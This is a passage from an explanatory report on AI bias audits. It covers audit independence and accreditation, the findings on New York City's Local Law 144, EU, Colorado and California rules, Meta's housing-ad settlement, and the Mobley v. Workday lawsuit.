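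An AI audit deserves less trust if the audited company chose the auditor and could withhold future work, and no one checked the result. A price too low to cover the cost of the analysis is also a warning sign.

### Proposals for accreditation, payment and access

Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, food, medicine and other fields, and used the results to propose a system for auditing AI. The system's main parts address different weaknesses, so adopting only one may achieve little.

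| Proposal | How it would work | Support from other fields | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | People report harm to a national database, and auditors examine systems that attract repeated complaints | Reports to the US vaccine database predicted real safety problems | Some harmed groups may report less |
| Accreditation | A professional body trains and approves auditors and can withdraw its approval | Better-trained teams found more violations at suppliers | Gujarat certified its auditors too |
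| Oversight board | A public body sets standards, polices conflicts of interest and may choose or pay auditors | Financial auditors did better work when a US oversight board could inspect them | The board needs money and expert staff |
| Guaranteed access | Approved auditors can examine confidential data and systems | All the established audit systems studied give auditors such access | Managers may still choose what auditors see |

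Raji and colleagues consider the lack of access the most serious weakness in current AI audits. They also want every audit registered and at least a summary published, so that a company could not hide a bad result. US financial regulation offers a compromise. The oversight board created after the Enron accounting scandal keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm corrects the defects within 12 months.

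Costanza-Chock and colleagues reached similar conclusions. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in or close to AI auditing, surveyed 152 people, and interviewed leaders in the field. Their recommendations include mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings for peer review, and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. The survey showed what practitioners wanted, but it could not show that those policies would work.

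The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a body to handle accreditation and funding, because companies now either evaluate the safety of their own systems or choose the outsiders who do. A fee on all developers could fund audits without letting any one of them reward a favourable report. The Gujarat experiment included this safeguard, which accreditation alone does not provide.

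Cost is a reasonable objection, especially for small firms. American listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules adopted after Enron, according to a study that Raji and colleagues cite. A general search for anything unethical about a system could become very expensive. But an audit can be limited to a narrower question, such as whether an advertising system breaks a particular housing law, and regulators can prioritize systems that are high-risk or attract complaints. A small employer could also share the cost of technical tests with the vendor's other clients, though it would still need to check the results for its own applicants.

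A shortage of expertise is harder to fix quickly. Only 56 of the people who answered Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey had taken part in an AI audit. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, inexperienced firms could meet the demand with cheap, superficial ones. Even experienced inspectors can be inconsistent. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The shortage and the inconsistency are good reasons to begin with the most consequential systems and let auditors repeat some of one another's work.

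Accreditation could make the shortage worse if it excluded people who already find problems. Raji and colleagues would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where speakers called for legal protection for outside evaluators, which would help those who work without a company's permission.

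Companies also worry about trade secrets. This concern justifies confidentiality rules but not refusing access, because an auditor can examine confidential material without publishing it. In its face recognition tests, NIST protects companies' models by having the companies run them through a special interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar terms for the most advanced AI models, under which independent experts would review confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

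### Internal teams, regulators and outsiders

An internal team can stop a biased model before it harms anyone. It can read the design documents, question the developers and retrain the model the same day, while an outsider may need months to prove that a problem exists. In Amsterdam, the city's own tests revealed the bias against migrants. Outside auditors are a poor substitute for an internal team, and a law that funded them by taking money from internal teams could make systems worse.

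Regulators can demand records that journalists and rejected applicants can't get, as New York's financial regulator did in the Apple Card case. But regulators have limited staff and can miss problems too. Raji and colleagues criticise the US Food and Drug Administration for relying largely on companies' own tests when it assesses medical AI. A 2022 US bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new staff positions to deal with automated decisions across the economy.

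Outside auditors are best at noticing what other auditors have overlooked and checking whether promised changes have happened. Repeated outside audits showed that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company said it would end the practice. The three kinds of auditor are most useful together, for instance when an outsider's test prompts a regulator to demand the records and the company's engineers correct the problem.

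Some AI companies now try to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organisations that allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and request publication delays. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will provide meaningful oversight.

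These evaluators can see much more than an ordinary user, but the company selected them and agreed the terms. They mostly study safety risks rather than bias in hiring or lending, but a bias auditor would face the same trade-off. Daily contact with the company may also affect the evaluators' judgement. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which credit rating teams made less accurate assessments when they dealt directly with the companies they rated. The right to publish protects evaluators from some of this pressure, but having a public body choose them would protect them more.

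### Audits that lend false legitimacy

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a harmful system. The face recognition company Clearview AI claimed that its system was 100% accurate for all demographic groups, according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU had not approved the product, and accuracy did not resolve the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected people's photographs.

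HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. ORCAA reviewed the documents for one assessment but did not test HireVue's data or models. HireVue required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Many researchers also objected when pymetrics advertised its Northeastern University audit as "third-party", because pymetrics had funded the study and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Unlike HireVue's auditors, the pymetrics team published its methods and results, so readers could judge the audit.

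If a company selects and pays the auditor, decides what to examine and controls the report, the result is close to an internal audit, even if the auditor is called independent. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argues that impartial investigators must be free to choose what they examine and how they describe their findings.

The danger grows when a favourable audit brings legal protection. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a system in which companies can volunteer for certification by private organisations that states have authorised. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes proposals that would give companies some legal immunity if they prove that they follow safety standards. Immunity could persuade companies to accept demanding tests that no law requires. But it could also prevent an applicant rejected by a certified system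 from suing over a harm that the certifier never looked for.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT's advice to policymakers, warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most and "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT gives the example of New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

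One safeguard is to limit any legal protection to the claim that the auditor tested. A vendor whose model passed on average across all its clients, for instance, should get no protection when an applicant challenges the model's use for one particular job. Another safeguard is to make auditors share the risk. A report by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, records a proposal from the charity ForHumanity to hold certified auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". Liability would discourage careless approvals, but it might also drive small auditors out of the market or lead others to test only what they can defend in court.

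### Systems that perhaps should not exist

Audits can also distract from whether anyone should build a system at all. In Amsterdam, each new fairness test kept the discussion on how to improve the model, although the Participation Council objected to scoring every welfare applicant in the first place.

Correcting a bias can create new harms. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to help train face recognition software. Software that recognises Black women more accurately is less likely to lead to a false accusation, but it also makes these women easier for the police to track.

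Audits sometimes help the people who want to stop a system. Campaigners and legislators cited *Gender Shades* when they called for limits on police use of face recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. The companies acted during nationwide protests against racism in policing, so the audit was at most one of several causes. But a campaign that relies on evidence of inaccuracy loses its main argument when the software improves, so people who object to the surveillance itself need to say so from the start.

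An auditor can find out who decided that a city should score its welfare applicants, whether they consulted the people affected, and whether they compared the system with doing nothing. The auditor has no special authority to make that decision, but if nobody consulted those people or made that comparison, the auditor should say so on the first page of any report on error rates.

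## What happened where audits were required by law?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. Two teams of researchers and the state comptroller have since examined how the law works in practice. Other governments have mostly chosen different approaches.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in New York City. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. The auditor may not have a financial stake in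 the employer, but the employer still hires the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

If the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then the impact ratios. If the tool scores people, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median.

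Few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio in the audit would be 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 from group A and 6 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The law does not forbid any audit result. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor does not have to examine age or disability, or check whether the tool picks good employees. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, which would give employers and vendors a reason to choose fairer tools.

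Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the call centre gives its software's score a weight of 34%, and an interview and a typing test 33% each, the law applies. If it changes the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and most applicants would get the same decision.

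### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. About five months after the law took effect, the students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs did not meet the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by post, or put the audit somewhere hard to find. Some may not have known about the law, or may have had an audit and decided not to publish it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

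Employers also had a financial reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines, which range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, add up to at most $547,500 a year. But publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more, and the law offers no protection against such a case. Employers with good results therefore had less to lose by publishing, which may help explain why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8.

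Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer in *Auditing the Audits*, and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the gap does not mean that 96% broke the law. But if the law was meant to show the public how large employers use such tools, it has shown very little.

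The city does not keep a public register of the audits, so finding them took the researchers hundreds of hours. Some employers and auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the smaller collection from the student project, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. These figures are compatible because an audit reports ratios for many groups. For example, if an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

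Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a selection rate below four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many reports gave no ratio for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native applicants.

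It was often unclear what the ratios described. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law allows auditors to combine records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical results. Shared data might explain this, but the reports did not clearly explain why.

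Another 16% of reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records. Some of these audits used a random number generator instead of the hiring tool to produce the applicants' scores, so their results provide no information about the tool.

Auditors also differed in how they calculated impact ratios. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio compares a group with the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. But 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used as the basis for comparison. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for.

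Companies made broad claims despite these gaps. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

### How much the missing data could hide

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and a few audits had more people with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let *a* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of them the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

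s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the reported rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 400 of the 800 applicants known to be in group A and 90 of the 200 known to be in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the ratio in the audit is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their group.

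| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Group B's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to group B | 90/300 to 190/300 | 0.60 to 1.27 |
| 20 belong to group B, the same share as among known applicants | 90/220 to 110/220 | 0.82 to 1.00 |

Under the first assumption, a tool could pass comfortably despite a serious disparity. Under the second, the ratio would stay above 0.8 even if the tool rejected every member of group B whose group was unknown.

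Across the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption. The share falls to 28% under the second because each group receives only part of the applicants with missing demographic data. The difference is greatest for small groups. For example, if an audit has ten known Pacific Islanders and 1,000 people of unknown race, almost any impact ratio is possible for Pacific Islanders under the first assumption.

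Neither percentage estimates how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. The first assumption cannot be true of every group at once, because the people whose race is unknown cannot all be Black and also all be Asian. The second is probably too reassuring, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it. Both also rely on the worst case about whom the tool rejected.

Employers could remove some of this uncertainty without asking anyone's race, because they know which applicants the tool selected. If it selected 50 of the 100 unknown applicants in the example, the ratio would be lowest if all 50 rejected applicants belonged to group B and none of the 50 selected did. With group A's rate still at 50%, that ratio would be 0.72, compared with 0.60 when all 100 could have been rejected members of group B. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates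 for people of unknown race or sex, which the law does not require.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants often cannot tell whether the law covers a tool. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's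 staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become its commissioner. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has more money and staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing systems and chatbots. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine said in autumn 2026 that the city would emphasise enforcing existing laws on AI.

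The department is therefore better able to find missing or defective audits. But even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 could not make an employer stop using a tool with a low impact ratio, because the law does not prohibit such tools.

### Who checks AI systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act treats systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, welfare and policing as high-risk, and requires their developers to manage risks, keep records and examine training data for possible bias. For most of these uses, including hiring and lending, the developer checks its own compliance, so the Act does not require an independent bias audit of a hiring tool. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

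Self-assessment is stricter here than it would be under Local Law 144, because authorities can demand the documentation and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private users, including lenders, must also assess how it could affect people's rights.

These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring. One of the standards, prEN 18283, covers managing bias and is still a draft. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The people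 writing prEN 18283 will therefore have a lot of influence over what counts as an adequate check for bias.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required annual impact assessments. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

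Companies will instead have to tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. People will be able to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider a decision that went against them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue.

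Colorado's new AI law is due to start on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In October 2026, the attorney general's office published draft rules and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The complaint about timing is reasonable, but a focus on intentional violations offers little to people harmed by unintentional bias.

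California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They do not require an audit, but when a worker sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that finds a disparity and ignores it could be worse off than under New York City's law, where publishing the figure is enough.

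From January 1, 2027, separate privacy rules will give Californians new rights over some automated decisions. Many systems may fall outside these rules, which apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A manager who reviews one case at a time can still miss a disparity between groups.

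California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors in the same month. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may do audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law also sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity, but it does not itself require anyone to have a hiring tool audited.

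SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems. It mainly addresses safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that they would create separate California standards before national and international ones were settled.

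| Law | Main concern | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Race and sex bias in hiring | An auditor the employer hires | In force |
| EU AI Act, rules for hiring tools | Risks to health, safety and rights, including bias | The developer | Due in December 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Openness about automated decisions | The attorney general | Due on January 1, 2027 |
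| California employment rules | Discrimination at work | The state's civil rights agency and courts | In force |
| California, SB 503 | Bias in tools that advise doctors | The developer | Signed |
| California, AB 1405 | Standards for AI auditors | A state agency | Register due by 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | Safety risks from AI | Designated outside organisations | Signed |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Independent auditors, every year | Signed |

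StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois passed its law in July 2026. California also now requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. American states are starting to require independent audits for dangers other than discrimination, while Colorado has dropped even the internal discrimination assessments it had planned. An auditor who checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon will not learn whether an employer's hiring tool rejects too many Black applicants.

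### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

A settlement can set more specific requirements than a general law. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over how Facebook chose who saw housing advertisements, and settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to build a system that would make the audience for each advertisement more closely match the mix of people eligible to see it.

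The two sides then agreed on targets. By the end of 2023, 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered had to have a difference of 10% or less between the two audiences when measured by sex, and 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. For example, if women made up half of the eligible audience and received 58% of the views, the difference would be 8%, which is within the limit. Guidehouse, an outside consultancy, checked the results every four months, and a federal court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

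*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* describes tests with real advertisements in which the new system reduced the differences. But it raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The agreement counted views rather than the number of people who saw an advertisement, and it allowed Meta to reduce a disparity by showing the advertisement less. If men saw an advertisement 600 times and women 400 times, Meta could equalise the figures by cutting the men's views to 400, without showing it to women more often. Another method tested in the study reduced the differences at a lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

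SafeRent sold landlords a tenant-screening score that, according to the tenants who sued, put Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers at a disadvantage. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to pay about $2.3 million and stop scoring voucher holders in this way. The settlement also gave the people affected more control over who checks the system, because a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score for voucher holders before SafeRent introduces it.

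### Mobley v. Workday

New York City's law places its duties on employers, but a lawsuit in California could make software vendors responsible too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in 2023.

Workday argued that employers, not their software supplier, make hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent, because employers had handed part of their traditional screening work to Workday. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claims. Workday had said in court filings that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

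These rulings concern who can be sued and who can join the case, and do not establish that the software discriminated. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), the case was still a test of vendors' liability in October 2026. Mills also describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a case about whether a company that scores applicants must follow the federal law on consumer reports. That law lets people see and dispute information about themselves.

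Plaintiffs in a lawsuit like Mobley's can choose which disparity to investigate and ask a court to order the company to produce its records, advantages that mandatory audits have lacked. Local Law 144 doesn't cover age, so a vendor could have perfect New York City audits and still discriminate against older applicants. But lawsuits are slow. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, nobody outside the case knows whether the claim is right.

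### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then closed complaints that rested only on unequal effects, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed such liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion calling disparate-impact liability in employment unconstitutional.

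The order's main reason, like the later opinion's, was that fear of liability pushes employers to decide by race. A second order, in December 2025, extended the argument to AI and named Colorado's original law as an example. It warned that banning algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false answers to avoid unequal effects. The concern has some basis, because equalising selection rates can make predictions less accurate.

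Critics reply that Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute by order. They add that the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, though it limited them to keep them from leading to quotas. Their most practical argument is that the EEOC's withdrawal leaves applicants with less evidence, even where their legal rights are unchanged, because the EEOC, unlike a rejected applicant, can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit.

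States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that its automated lending model had put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair denials and worse terms. The settlement requires the company to test its models. But applicants in states without such enforcement have to rely on private lawsuits.

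New York City's published audits cannot show whether fear of liability makes companies adjust scores by race. Ratios just above 0.8 could come from fair tools, from employers that published only good results, or from vendors that tuned their software to pass. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need to see how the vendor built the model, and Local Law 144 does not guarantee that access.

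### Which features went with better results

The clearest evidence that a disparity shrank after outside checks began comes from Meta's settlement. The settlement named the system to change, set a numerical limit and a deadline, and let a court enforce them. Local Law 144 has none of these features. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since Meta was a single rich company that outside researchers had already studied for years, while the city had to deal with thousands of employers. Still, the comparison fits the evidence from Gujarat, where truthful reports reduced pollution under a regulator that could punish the worst offenders.

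The settlement also shows that a target can be met in an unhelpful way. A better target would have counted the people reached and prevented Meta from equalising access by reducing it. A hiring law that only banned impact ratios below 0.8 would have a similar weakness, because an employer could comply by using the median as the cut-off in its audit and a much stricter one in practice. The law would also penalise some employers for chance results in small groups. A safer rule would treat a low ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses as a reason to investigate, and require the employer to justify or change the tool.

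Who decides whether an audit is necessary matters as much as the target. Nobody disputed that the settlement covered Facebook's housing advertisements, whereas New York City's employers largely decide whether the law covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the authorities before using a tool. Employers that claim an exemption could be required to register that claim too, so that officials could check a sample.

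Someone also has to repeat part of the auditors' work. From the 32 published audits alone, the comptroller found at least 16 more possible problems than the city had, so many of them were not hard to find. Rechecking the published audits would still miss anything the employer left out. If officials could demand the underlying counts, they could check whether an audit used the employer's own applicants and real cut-off, and did not rely solely on a random number generator.
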